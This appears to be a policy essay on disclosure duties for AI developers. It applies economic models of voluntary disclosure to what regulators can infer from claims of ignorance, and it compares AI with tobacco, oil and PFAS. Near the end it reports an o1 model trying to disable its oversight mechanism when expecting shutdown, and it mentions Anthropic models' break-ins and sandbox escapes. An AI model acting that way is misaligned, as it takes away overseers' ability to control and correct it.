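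| What does a model do when a realistic task has no permitted solution? | Untested until the developer builds such a test | Anthropic had no test of this kind for hacking before its incidents |
| How much is AI speeding up the developer's own research? | Private knowledge and shared ignorance | Anthropic holds the data, but neither it nor METR is sure how to read them |
| Does heavy use harm people? | Untested over months, shared ignorance over decades | A developer could follow willing users, but the products are too new for long-run evidence |
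| How will AI change employment? | Shared ignorance | The answer depends on what employers and workers do |
| What happens when many companies' agents interact? | Shared ignorance | Each developer sees only its own agents |

A duty to report is most useful for the questions about dangerous tasks and research speed, because developers already have results or data on them. For break-ins and impossible tasks, the law would also have to require developers to search their records or run the test.

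How legislators write a substantive rule determines which rows it depends on. A ban on releasing models that pass a given hacking test needs only the first row, because passing the test triggers the ban. A rule that allows release once the developer has proved its model safe depends on the second and third rows, and no developer could honestly meet it at present. Barnett and Thiergart would accept that consequence. They propose that regulation could halt development when a company cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests, and they think companies cannot currently justify many of them. Someone who finds this too drastic could still support the ban, which doesn't require anyone to prove that a model is safe.

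Policies on employment, or on markets full of AI agents, depend mainly on the last two rows. Even a fully open developer would have little to report about them. Governments would need figures from employers and records from several AI companies that someone could examine together.

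## What can a regulator infer when a developer says it does not know?

Suppose a regulator asks an AI company whether its new model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and the company answers that it does not know. A company that has never run the test would say this, but so might one that ran it and disliked the result. Economists have studied this problem since about 1980, mostly in retail and the stock market, and their models show fairly precisely how much weight a regulator should give the answer.

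### Why silence can give a company away

In the simplest case, the regulator knows that every developer has a result. For example, five developers might each have tested a model for safety, with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, where higher is safer. The regulator knows the five scores but not which developer got which. Each developer wants the regulator to think well of its model, and can keep its score private but cannot publish a false one.

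If all five keep quiet, the regulator can only assume the average, 0.5, for each. The developer with 0.9 does better by publishing, so it publishes. The remaining four average 0.4, so the developer with 0.7 publishes too. The average then drops to 0.3, and the developer with 0.5 publishes. The last two average 0.2, so the developer with 0.3 publishes. The fifth developer can stay silent, but the regulator now knows that it scored 0.1.

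Firms known to hold evidence end up disclosing nearly all of it, because others take silence as bad news. This is called unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained it with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. If the seller labels the box "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. The argument doesn't depend on competition, so it would apply even to a developer whose model had no rival.

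Grossman asked what a law requiring disclosure would add to a law against lying, and where unravelling works, the answer is nothing. In its pure form, the theory is therefore an argument against reporting duties for AI companies, since a ban on false statements and a suspicious regulator would be enough.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which a salesman or a regulated firm chooses what data to show a buyer or a regulator. He acknowledged his strong assumption that the buyer can check both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested that later work study a seller whose stock of data the buyer cannot verify.

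He did solve a variation that fits AI fairly well, in which the seller has many pieces of data and the buyer has time to take in only a few. The seller then reports the most favourable ones. If a company has run 200 tests and a regulator has enough staff to study only ten results, the regulator should expect to see the best ten and should assume that none of the other 190 is better than the worst of those.

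### When a company may have no result

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. One answer is that investors can't be sure the manager has any news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this model, in which managers never disclose some of their bad news.

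A company can prove that its model scored 0.9 by producing the test, but it cannot prove that it has no test result. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter, in *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*, explicitly assume that an uninformed manager has no credible way to say so. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds the same feature in several later models where unravelling fails. Since a company with a bad result can also say "we do not know", a regulator can infer no more from those words than from silence.

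To see how much companies hide, suppose that safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that each company has a result with probability *q*. The regulator knows *q*, but not which companies have results. It assigns every silent company the average score of all the silent companies, so a company publishes only if its score beats that average, the cut-off *t*.

Two groups stay silent. Companies without a result make up 1 − *q* of the total and would score 1/2 on average. Companies hiding a score below *t* make up *qt* of the total and average *t*/2. A company scoring exactly *t* does equally well by publishing or by keeping quiet, so the average for the two groups together must itself be *t*:

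*t* = [(1 − *q*)/2 + *qt*²/2] ÷ [(1 − *q*) + *qt*]

The rest is algebra:

- Multiply both sides by the bottom of the fraction, then by two, and collect terms: *qt*² = (1 − *q*)(1 − 2*t*).
- Add (1 − *q*)*t*² to both sides: *t*² = (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*)².
- Take square roots, writing *s* for the square root of 1 − *q*: *t* = *s*(1 − *t*).
- Solve for *t*: *t* = *s*/(1 + *s*).

The same algebra shows that a share *s* of all companies stays silent, and that a share 1 − *s* of the silent companies is hiding something.

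| Chance that a company has a result (*q*) | Companies publish scores above (*t*) | Companies that stay silent | Silent companies hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.96 | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Suppose there are 100 companies and *q* is 0.75. Twenty-five have no result. Of the other 75, a third scored below 1/3 and keep quiet, so 25 of the 50 silent companies are hiding a bad result. If *q* is 0.96, only four companies have no result and 16 are hiding one, which is four in five of the silent companies. Silence is more suspicious at the higher *q*, even though fewer companies are hiding a result, because the number with no result falls much further.

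A regulator should therefore give less weight to a developer's claim of ignorance the more that developer is known to test. This penalizes honest companies, because a company that really has no result would deserve an estimate of 0.5 but gets 0.33 in one case and 0.17 in the other. The estimates are lower because companies with bad results also claim ignorance to hide them.

A regulator would also be wrong to assume the worst about every silent company unless *q* is 1. Kevin Smith notes in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that this model's estimate is the lowest that any pattern of hiding could justify.

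### How likely is it that the developer has the answer?

The value of *q* depends on the question. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model. So a large developer that says it does not know how its latest release performs on an ordinary hacking test is claiming to be a rare exception, and the bottom rows of the table apply.

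For other questions *q* is close to zero. No developer has a result on how AI will affect employment in ten years, so when a developer says it does not know, the regulator should leave its estimate unchanged.

The hard cases are questions that may still be untested. In June 2026 a regulator would have been wrong to assume that Anthropic knew about its models' break-ins. A large developer that pleaded ignorance of such incidents would be harder to believe now that its rivals' cases have given it a reason to search its logs. So *q* can change within weeks, and a regulator has to estimate it from what it knows of a company's size, its past publications and the tests its rivals run. (A company can also lower *q* itself by avoiding a test so as to have nothing to report.)

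Even a good estimate of *q* can't show for certain whether a particular company is hiding a result. If four in five silent companies are hiding one, a regulator can't fine a company on those odds, but it can use them to decide whose records to inspect.

### Where AI companies differ from the model

In the model, anyone can verify a published score, but published AI scores are much harder to verify. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) looked at 180 combinations of an AI model and a benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the developers supplied none. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that companies may change an AI model after release without announcing it, in which case the published evaluation may no longer describe the model people are using.

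If nobody can check a score, a company with a bad result does better to publish a flattering number than to stay silent. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of how hidden quality affects markets for AI, notes that unravelling is often incomplete in practice and that AI suppliers can advertise good benchmark results while playing down limitations and safety risks.

The model also allows companies to stay silent but not to lie. A company with many alarming test results can still truthfully say, with careful wording, that it does not know whether its AI system is dangerous, because the tests leave so much uncertain. A regulator would do better to ask which tests the company has run on the system and what the results were. Those questions have definite answers, and if the company answers falsely, someone may later be able to prove it.

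Some companies have innocent reasons for silence. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added to the theory a cost of disclosure, such as the loss of a trade secret. Suppose every company has a result, everyone knows this, and publishing costs 0.1. In Smith's version of the model, a company publishes only if its score beats the average of the silent companies by at least 0.1. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that average is half the cut-off for publishing, so the cut-off is 0.2, twice the cost. A fifth of companies then stay silent, although nobody believes they are ignorant.

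*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that unravelling can still lead to full disclosure despite a small cost, as long as no company would do worse by disclosing than by letting everyone assume the worst about it. In the example, a company with a score of 0.05 would do worse by disclosing, since the cost would leave it at −0.05, so it stays silent.

Security gives AI companies an unusually good reason to stay silent about a flaw that a model has found, but that reason expires once the flaw is fixed. Christina Zhu, in slides on Verrecchia's paper, suggests that the cost of disclosure may fall over time and lower the cut-off for disclosing, which could explain why some companies report late. A regulator therefore has less reason to accept silence about a flaw that was fixed six months ago than about one that is still open.

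Security and trade secrets are weaker reasons for refusing a confidential report, as Winter and Bullock propose, than for refusing a public one. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also favoured sharing sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies. If a company still won't talk when offered a confidential channel, the regulator can reasonably put less weight on innocent explanations for its silence. Fear of lawsuits would remain, so the participants suggested legal protection for companies that report.

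Companies are sometimes more candid than the model predicts. Smith points out that managers often disclose bad news, and cites research finding that models of voluntary disclosure cannot explain how often they do. Managers may want a reputation for openness, or fear being sued for disclosing too late. Anthropic, for example, disclosed figures on its AI model's sandbox escapes. Such candour would make the table's figures for hiding too high, while trade secrets would make them too low.

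### Leaks, audits and proof of testing

In the model, the risk of a leak pushes companies to publish only if they lose something extra by being caught. Take *q* at 0.75 again, and suppose that each hidden result has an even chance of leaking. Without that extra loss, a company risks nothing by hiding a bad score, because a leak leaves it no worse off than publishing would have, and if nothing leaks it passes for a company that never ran the test. The regulator also thinks a little better of companies about which nothing has leaked, so the cut-off below which companies hide their scores rises from 0.33 to 0.39. More companies try to hide, but the public still learns more overall because half the hidden results come out.

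Leaks work much better when combined with penalties. If a company that is caught loses a further 0.2, in fines or lost trust, the cut-off drops to about 0.21.

Jung and Kwon describe another way for hidden results to emerge. After bad news arrives from outside, the company discloses its own result to show that things are not as bad as people fear. Suppose *q* is 0.75 and a company is withholding a score of 0.2. An unexpected news report then proves that the score is below 0.3. The same calculation on this shorter scale gives a cut-off of 0.1, so the company now gains by publishing its 0.2. Publishing reveals that it had the result all along, unless it ran the test after the report appeared, which a dated record would confirm or rule out.

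An audit, unlike a leak, can clear a company that really doesn't know. Suppose an auditor can go through a developer's records and certify that no result exists. With *q* at 0.75, a certificate would raise an honest company's estimate from 1/3 to 1/2, so the company has a reason to ask for one. Once every honest company has a certificate, the only companies still silent are those hiding a result, and unravelling starts again. If audits were free and reliable, the regulator wouldn't need to make them compulsory, but real audits are neither. Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts missed a break-in, and an outside auditor would know less about where to look.

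Registering tests in advance would make the auditor's job easier. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes such a scheme for checking claims that AI agents have made discoveries. Whoever runs the test must first register the task, model, tools, budget and stopping rules, and an unfinished run still counts against a fixed allowance. A regulator could use a similar register of safety tests to see which results were never reported.

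Hardware may also help. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural tests, cites a 2025 proposal by Christoph Schnabl and colleagues to verify safety benchmarks with trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off parts of a processor. This could prove that a company ran a particular test, but not that it ran no others, which is what a claim of ignorance depends on.

An audit can be informative even if the company may suppress its findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with outside reviews that a developer hosts, discusses an exit clause that would let the developer block publication of the findings but still require it to disclose the review's purpose and dates. A developer that used the clause would reveal that findings exist, which puts *q* at 1, so it could no longer claim ignorance. It could still claim that the findings must stay secret,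 but that would be less convincing if the contract already let it ask for sensitive passages to be removed, an arrangement the paper also considers.

### Tests the regulator has never heard of

All of this assumes that the regulator knows what to ask about, and it may not. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, assume without measuring it that developers often have private benchmarks, sets of test tasks that outside evaluators never see. This is plausible, since developers have much more money than outside evaluators. A regulator that has never thought of a test cannot estimate the chance that a company has run it.

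Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep secrets too. If it publishes a fixed list of tests, a developer that wants a high score will train for that list and gains nothing from improving on anything else. If the evaluator draws its tests at random from an undisclosed collection, the developer has to prepare for anything the collection might contain. A developer that knows of a danger the evaluator has missed may assume that the evaluator knows about it too, and deal with the danger to be safe. How well this works depends on the developer's guesses about what might be tested. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is small when those guesses are close to what matters in real use.

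The advantage shrinks as developers see which tests come up. Truong and colleagues simulated this with data from 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a widely used exam-style benchmark. In their simulation, tasks drew on eight skills, but the evaluator knew about only four. When the evaluator never revised its collection of tasks, the loss from developers specialising kept growing over 200 rounds, and it grew faster the more tasks each round revealed. When the evaluator kept finding and filling gaps, the loss peaked and then declined. The worst combination was publishing every task and updating rarely, which they say is the default for many benchmarks.

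Truong and colleagues concede that secret tests make it harder for the public to check the evaluator. A score based on only a few random tasks is also noisy. A surprise test gives the developer a reason to fix problems but not to disclose them, so the results of its private benchmarks stay private. The evaluator needs another way to learn what its tests miss, and one source that Truong and colleagues recommend is reports of failures after release.

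## How did claims of uncertainty delay rules on tobacco, oil and chemicals, and is AI alike?

In the economists' models, a company with bad news keeps quiet and hopes to pass for a company with no news. Real companies have sometimes gone further and told the public that the science was unsettled, as cigarette makers did for about half a century and oil companies did too. People who oppose delaying AI rules often cite these industries. Casper and colleagues describe a shared "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which companies fund doubt about a danger and then cite the doubt as a reason to wait.

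The histories of tobacco, oil and chemicals differ most in how much outsiders already knew, which determines whether a duty to report would have helped.

### Tobacco

On 14 December 1953, the heads of nearly all the big American cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, according to Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*. Newspapers had begun to cover research that linked smoking with lung cancer, and the companies decided to respond with public relations. Three weeks later they ran a full-page advertisement, TIRC's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), in more than 400 newspapers. It told readers that experts disagreed about what caused lung cancer and that there was "no proof" that smoking did. It also announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC), through which the companies would pay for studies of smoking and health.

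The January 1954 advertisement was right that the mouse experiments in the news did not settle whether smoking caused cancer in people. But large studies of patients had pointed to smoking as a cause since 1950, and Bommasani and Singer cite American Cancer Society research from later in 1954 that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers.

By the early 1960s, the tobacco companies' staff largely agreed with the critics. In a November 1961 memo quoted by Kluger, a historian of the industry, Philip Morris's head of research, Helmut Wakeham, reported that his laboratory had confirmed at least traces of 42 carcinogens in cigarette smoke. Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote in a 1963 memo reproduced by PBS that one would hope to prove smoke played no part in cancer, "but the odds are greatly against success".

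The public message hardly changed. A 1969 Brown & Williamson document proposed printing the industry's side in cigarette advertisements. "Doubt is our product," it said, because doubt could compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* says the document's authorship is uncertain. A less famous memo from 1972 is more relevant to delay. In it, Fred Panzer, who worked in public relations for the industry's trade association, described nearly 20 years of a "holding strategy". SourceWatch quotes him as saying that the strategy meant creating doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it", and encouraging scientific research as the only way to resolve the question.

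So the companies could gain time by paying for research and calling for more of it, whether or not they were sincere. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* says the TIRC offered well-paid work to scientists willing to cast doubt on the evidence. It also blames governments, universities and health organisations, arguing that they got used to money for endless research and did too little with the results.

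S. J. Green, a former research director of British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay", as quoted in Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*. He thought governments should do what was reasonable in the circumstances. His view carries weight because he had watched the strategy from inside the industry. His standard is less helpful where the evidence is thin on all sides, because people will then disagree about what is reasonable.

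The companies' conduct came before a federal court in *United States v. Philip Morris*. On 17 August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found "overwhelming evidence" that they had violated racketeering laws, California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* reported. Her later order, which Public Citizen reproduces, lists five subjects on which they had deceived the public:

- the harm that smoking does;
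- how addictive it is;
- the supposed benefits of "light" and "low tar" cigarettes;
- the design of cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine;
- the harm from other people's smoke.

By the 1950s, outsiders had good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Knowledge of how cigarettes were designed was much closer to private, because only the manufacturers had the engineering records.

By the time of the judgment, the industry's lawyers were defending against smokers' lawsuits with nearly the opposite argument, which the Stanford historian Robert Proctor summed up as "everyone knew but no one had proof" (quoted in Medical Xpress, *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says*, 2007). Under this argument, smokers who fell ill were solely responsible for their illness.

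### Oil

The oil industry's knowledge is easier to measure because its scientists wrote down numbers. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers from Exxon and, after a 1999 merger, ExxonMobil. Twelve of these contained a total of 16 global temperature forecasts, made between 1977 and 2003, that could be compared with later measurements.

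The simplest way to check a forecast is to compare the rate of warming it predicted with the rate measured. Supran and his co-authors counted a forecast as accurate if the difference was within the statistical margin of error. Ten of the 16 forecasts met this standard.

That check can be unfair to a good model. A climate forecast includes a guess about how much carbon dioxide people will emit, and a wrong guess gives a wrong temperature even if the physics is right. A second check therefore looks at how much warming the model produces for a given amount of extra heating:

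implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in heating)

Heating here is measured in watts per square metre, and doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.7. Twelve of the 16 forecasts passed this check. Because some forecasts came from the same graph, the paper also counts each graph or table once, which gives 10 out of 12 on the first check and 9 out of 12 on the second. The pass rates range from 63% to 83%.

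People often repeat those two percentages and can easily misread them. They give the share of Exxon's forecasts that turned out to be right, but Bommasani and Singer's statement that the company's researchers modelled warming "with 63%-83% accuracy" sounds like a measure of how close the forecasts came. Supran and colleagues measure closeness with a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming that the climate would not warm. Exxon's forecasts averaged 67%, and academic and government models of the period averaged 69%.

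Exxon's executives sounded much less sure than this. A 1988 internal memo advised the company to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. The company's own 1982 forecast implied a difference of about 1.3°C.

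Exxon's scientists had doubts. Their forecasts had a margin of error of about 21%, slightly wider than the 16% of independent researchers. But that range did not include zero warming, and no company scientist suggested that human-caused warming would not happen. Supran and Oreskes have given expert help in some of the lawsuits against oil companies, and ExxonMobil disputes the charge that it misled anyone. Neither fact affects the arithmetic, which others can repeat from the published forecasts.

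Little of this was secret, which complicates an argument about private knowledge. Five of the twelve documents were published papers, and Exxon's scientists built most of their models with academics. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences had given the government a similar estimate of warming in 1979. An official who read Exxon's files in 1985 would have learned almost nothing new about the climate. But she would have learned that Exxon's scientists agreed with the Academy, which would have been useful to know the next time the company's executives told her that the science was too weak to act on.

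The industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, had also been warned about climate change. Bommasani and Singer report that it commissioned a study in 1968 that linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down climate risks, six months after an engineer had warned its internal task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

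### Chemicals

PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals that hardly break down. Manufacturers have used them since the 1940s in non-stick pans, stain-resistant fabrics and firefighting foam. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compares 39 industry documents, dated 1961 to 2006, with the published research. The documents concern DuPont, which made Teflon, and 3M, which made Scotchgard. Robert Bilott, a lawyer who sued DuPont, had obtained them through the courts.

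In 1961 DuPont's chief toxicologist found that Teflon ingredients enlarged rats' livers even at low doses, and she advised staff to handle the ingredients "with extreme care". A 1970 memo reported that C8, the companies' name for PFOA, was "highly toxic when inhaled". In 1979 two dogs died within two days of a single dose.

DuPont then looked at eight pregnancies among its exposed employees and found that two of the babies were born with eye or face defects. Two cases in eight are too few to prove anything, but they were a strong reason to study more people. The company moved women away from C8, but in 1981 it told employees that it knew of "no evidence of birth defects" caused by C8 at DuPont. A 1980 company memo had compared C8's toxicity with that of table salt.

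Gaber and colleagues say the industry knew of the danger 40 years before public health researchers did. This overstates the gap because it compares a 1970 finding in animals with proof of disease in humans around 2011. Independent researchers published studies of liver damage in animals during the 1980s, so the companies were about 20 years ahead on that effect. Gaber and colleagues also used a small sample, as they acknowledge, and it came from a lawyer building a case against DuPont.

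Even so, these documents show, as the Exxon files do not, that outsiders did not know what the companies knew. A search of the medical literature to 2002 found 595 studies, only 66 of them from before 1980. Until at least 1990, researchers could not buy the radioactively labelled PFOA needed to trace the chemical through the body. Gaber and colleagues conclude that the companies relied on "the production of silence" more than on doubt.

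The companies also left much unexamined. 3M's researchers had found PFAS in fish by the 1970s, and DuPont learned early that a plant was contaminating local drinking water. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, a medical review, describes as remarkable how little these findings prompted either company to carry out in-depth studies. In the terms used for AI, the public lacked both the companies' private knowledge and answers to questions that had not been tested.

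Federal limits on PFAS in drinking water, set in April 2024, allow four parts per trillion each of PFOA and a related chemical, PFOS. Water suppliers have until 2029 to comply. In May 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed giving suppliers two more years to meet these limits and removing the limits on some other PFAS. Neither change was final on 21 November, according to *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026).

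### How much of the delay did the claims cause?

| | Tobacco | Oil | PFAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private finding | 42 carcinogens in smoke (1961) | Accurate warming forecast (1982) | Liver damage in rats (1961) |
| Public statement | "No proof" that smoking causes lung cancer (1954) | Too uncertain for reasonable predictions (2000) | No evidence of birth defects (1981) |
| Good evidence outside the industry | 1950s | About 1979 | 1980s for animals, 2000s for people |
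| First national US rules | Warning on packs (1966), end of broadcast advertising (1971), federal regulation of the product (2009) | Greenhouse gas limits for new cars (2010) | Drinking-water limits (2024) |

Secrecy can delay rules only while outsiders lack the evidence, so it explains little of the delay for tobacco or oil, and perhaps half of the delay for PFAS. In all three industries, governments took 20 years or more to impose strong rules after independent scientists had good evidence. Public claims of doubt may have added to those years, but so may lobbying, cost and ordinary politics.

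The first tobacco rule came fairly quickly after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. From 1966, every American cigarette packet had to carry a weakly worded warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Bommasani and Singer report that tobacco companies lobbied for this single line and fought a proposal in South Dakota to put a skull and crossbones on the packet. The federal law also stopped states from requiring anything stronger. By then the companies had partly lost the argument about evidence, but they still had enough support in Congress to shape the rule.

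Britain is a rough comparison for the United States. It had much the same research, and its cigarette makers also called the evidence incomplete. Britain took cigarette advertisements off television in 1965, about five years before the United States did, but British packets carried no health warning until 1971, five years after American ones. Doubt about the science can hardly explain why each country acted faster on one measure and slower on the other.

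On climate, cost seems to have mattered at least as much as doubt. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that left out developing countries, a position senators could support without disputing the science. In 2001, President George W. Bush cited both higher energy prices and "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge" when he declined to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government study that Bommasani and Singer cite, estimated that cutting emissions would cost about 1% of the world's yearly output and that inaction would cost at least five times as much. But 1% is a large sum to ask of voters for a benefit that comes mostly later and partly to other countries.

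The current dispute over PFAS is even less about whether the chemicals cause harm. The lead challenger to the 2024 standards in court is an association of water suppliers, who have to pay for the filters. The Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* records that the EPA asked the court to strike down four of the six standards, arguing that the agency had followed the wrong procedure.

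Some of the scientific uncertainty was real. In 2016 the EPA declined to base its advisory level for PFOS on damage to the immune system, because it lacked data on human doses and confirmation of the effect at low doses. New Jersey based its own limit on the same effect. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water*, which describes the disagreement, concludes that science influences such assessments, but so do political, social and economic pressures. It also cites industry documents about a strategy to "command the science".

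Rules for other technologies took a long time even when no one was hiding evidence. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and American regulators required belts in new cars from 1968, despite car makers' objections. As late as 1984, a poll found that 65% of Americans opposed laws requiring people to wear them. Early internet security is an even clearer case. Researchers published warnings in the 1970s, and in 1988 a student's program got out of his control and infected between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. Bommasani and Singer, who describe both cases, note that the government prosecuted the student and left the weaknesses in place.

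The claims of doubt had some effect. They reached smokers as well as legislators, and smokers who believed the harm was still in question had less reason to quit. The claims also gave politicians with other motives for holding back a respectable reason to do so. But nobody can say how many years of delay they added, and Bommasani and Singer's suggestion that stronger warnings would have changed smoking habits more is plausible but unproven.

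Secrecy had a clearer effect on one American tobacco rule. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may regulate a product as a drug if its maker intends it to affect the body. In the 1990s the agency's commissioner, David Kessler (no relation to the judge), used internal company documents to argue that cigarette makers intended nicotine to do this, and in 1996 the FDA claimed the power to regulate cigarettes. It could not easily have made that case from published research. But the Supreme Court struck down the rule in 2000 because Congress had not given the agency this power, and Congress did not grant it until 2009.

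### When early action rested on weak evidence

These histories are famous because the products turned out to be deadly or damaging and because lawsuits forced companies to release their files. That makes them a poor guide to how often industries that plead uncertainty are lying. Suppose 100 industries ask a government to wait for better evidence. Twenty know that their product is dangerous, and the other 80 don't know whether theirs is. Lawyers later obtain the files of ten of the 20. Most of the other 80 products prove harmless, so nobody sues or reads the files. Historians would then have ten sets of documents, all showing deceit, even though 80 of the 100 industries were honest.

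Industry objections to the evidence are sometimes right, as they were for the artificial sweetener saccharin. In 1977 a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats fed very large amounts of it. American law prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in animals, so the FDA proposed a ban. Makers of diet food and drink objected that tumours in rats proved little about people. Congress suspended the ban, asked for more research, and required a label stating that saccharin caused cancer in laboratory animals. Scientists eventually found that the tumours came from a process in the rats' bladders that does not occur in humans. The government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000, and Congress repealed the label requirement the same year.

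For 23 years, people read a warning on saccharin that was accurate about rats but misled them about the risk to humans. The mistake did fairly little harm, because saccharin stayed on sale and Congress could remove the label as soon as the science changed. A ban based on the same evidence would have done more damage, since diabetics had few other sweeteners at the time. The case supports a high standard of proof for substantive rules and a lower one for rules about information.

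The limits on silicone breast implants did more harm. In 1992 the FDA, under David Kessler, restricted them to women who joined clinical studies, most of whom were having surgery after cancer. Patients had reported diseases of the immune system, but there was little evidence that the implants caused them. Thousands of women sued, and Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1995. A 1999 Institute of Medicine review found no convincing evidence that implants caused such diseases, and the FDA allowed the implants back on general sale in 2006.

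Critics of early regulation are right to cite this case, because many women lost a choice for 14 years over a danger that mostly wasn't there. But Kessler's complaint was that companies had sold implants for about 30 years without doing the studies that would show whether they were safe. He had not claimed to know that they were harmful. The restriction helped to get their safety tested. The longer record also turned up a possible link between implants and a rare cancer of the immune system, which the FDA reported in 2011. Nobody had been looking for such a link in 1992.

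Early action on incomplete evidence has also worked. In 1974 two chemists proposed that the gases in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned the gases from most spray cans in 1978, against the industry's advice. British scientists did not discover the hole in the ozone layer until 1985.

For a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had described as unnecessary regulation. They judged that only four, including saccharin, clearly were. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not settled the question. The figure probably undercounts false alarms, since some unsettled dangers may turn out to be imaginary, and Tickner is a known supporter of precaution. Still, it suggests that false alarms like saccharin are unusual.

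### Is AI alike?

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani and Singer use tobacco and oil as case studies, but say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives. They conclude that governments should "trust but verify", using what companies know about their own products and having someone independent check it. A strength of this advice is that it doesn't depend on whether the companies are dishonest, because of the four features that matter most for the comparison, some make AI resemble tobacco and oil and others don't.

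| | Tobacco | Oil | PFAS | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did companies hold important results privately? | Mainly on nicotine and design | Few | Yes | Yes |
| Did companies publicly deny or doubt the danger? | Yes, for decades | Yes, for decades | Sometimes, though they mostly kept silent | Rarely; several have warned of it |
| Did companies fund outside research? | Yes, partly to create doubt | Yes, including joint work with academics | Little evidence in the documents | Yes, on a large scale |
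| Did good rules depend on facts that only companies had? | Only some rules | Hardly | Yes, until about 2000 | For rules about particular models, yes |

AI companies do keep many results private, as the German wiki and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra showed in 2026. But they also publish findings that a cigarette company would have kept secret, and Philip Morris did nothing comparable with its list of 42 carcinogens. Bommasani and Singer collect several such findings from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI reported that its o1 model, when led to believe it would be shut down, tried to disable the mechanism overseeing it 5% of the time. In April 2025 the company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

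Some of this candour may be advertising. A carcinogen makes a cigarette worse, but the knowledge of biology that makes a model dangerous also makes it useful, so a warning about the danger also promotes the model. Advertising can't explain why a company would publish its model's attempts to escape supervision, since few customers want a model that does this. Reputation, the views of staff and a real concern for safety all seem likelier reasons.

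Companies' disclosures are still uneven. Bommasani and Singer cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. Developers averaged 47% for information about risks, 31% for what they had done to reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models after release. The scores are two years old, but events in 2026 fit the same pattern.

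AI differs most from tobacco in who raises the doubts. Some AI developers have warned of catastrophe and asked for rules, while the people who call the evidence too thin are more often legislators, investors and academics, many of whom have never seen the companies' internal results. To show how familiar the doubters' arguments are, Casper and colleagues print three quotations with the subject removed and invite the reader to guess the source. The quotations come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and Lofgren's 2024 letter to Newsom about AI.

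The exercise is clever but proves little, because people who sincerely want better evidence use the same words as people who are stalling. A 1977 quotation from the makers of diet drinks would have fit just as well. A better test is whether the speaker has private evidence that contradicts the public doubt, as Exxon did. No document made public so far shows an AI company telling the public that a danger was uncertain after its own tests had settled the matter. The nearest case is Anthropic's early claim that its models' break-ins were more an operational failure than misalignment, which the company withdrew on its own initiative within two months. However, AI companies' files are mostly still closed, and it took lawsuits to open those of the cigarette makers.

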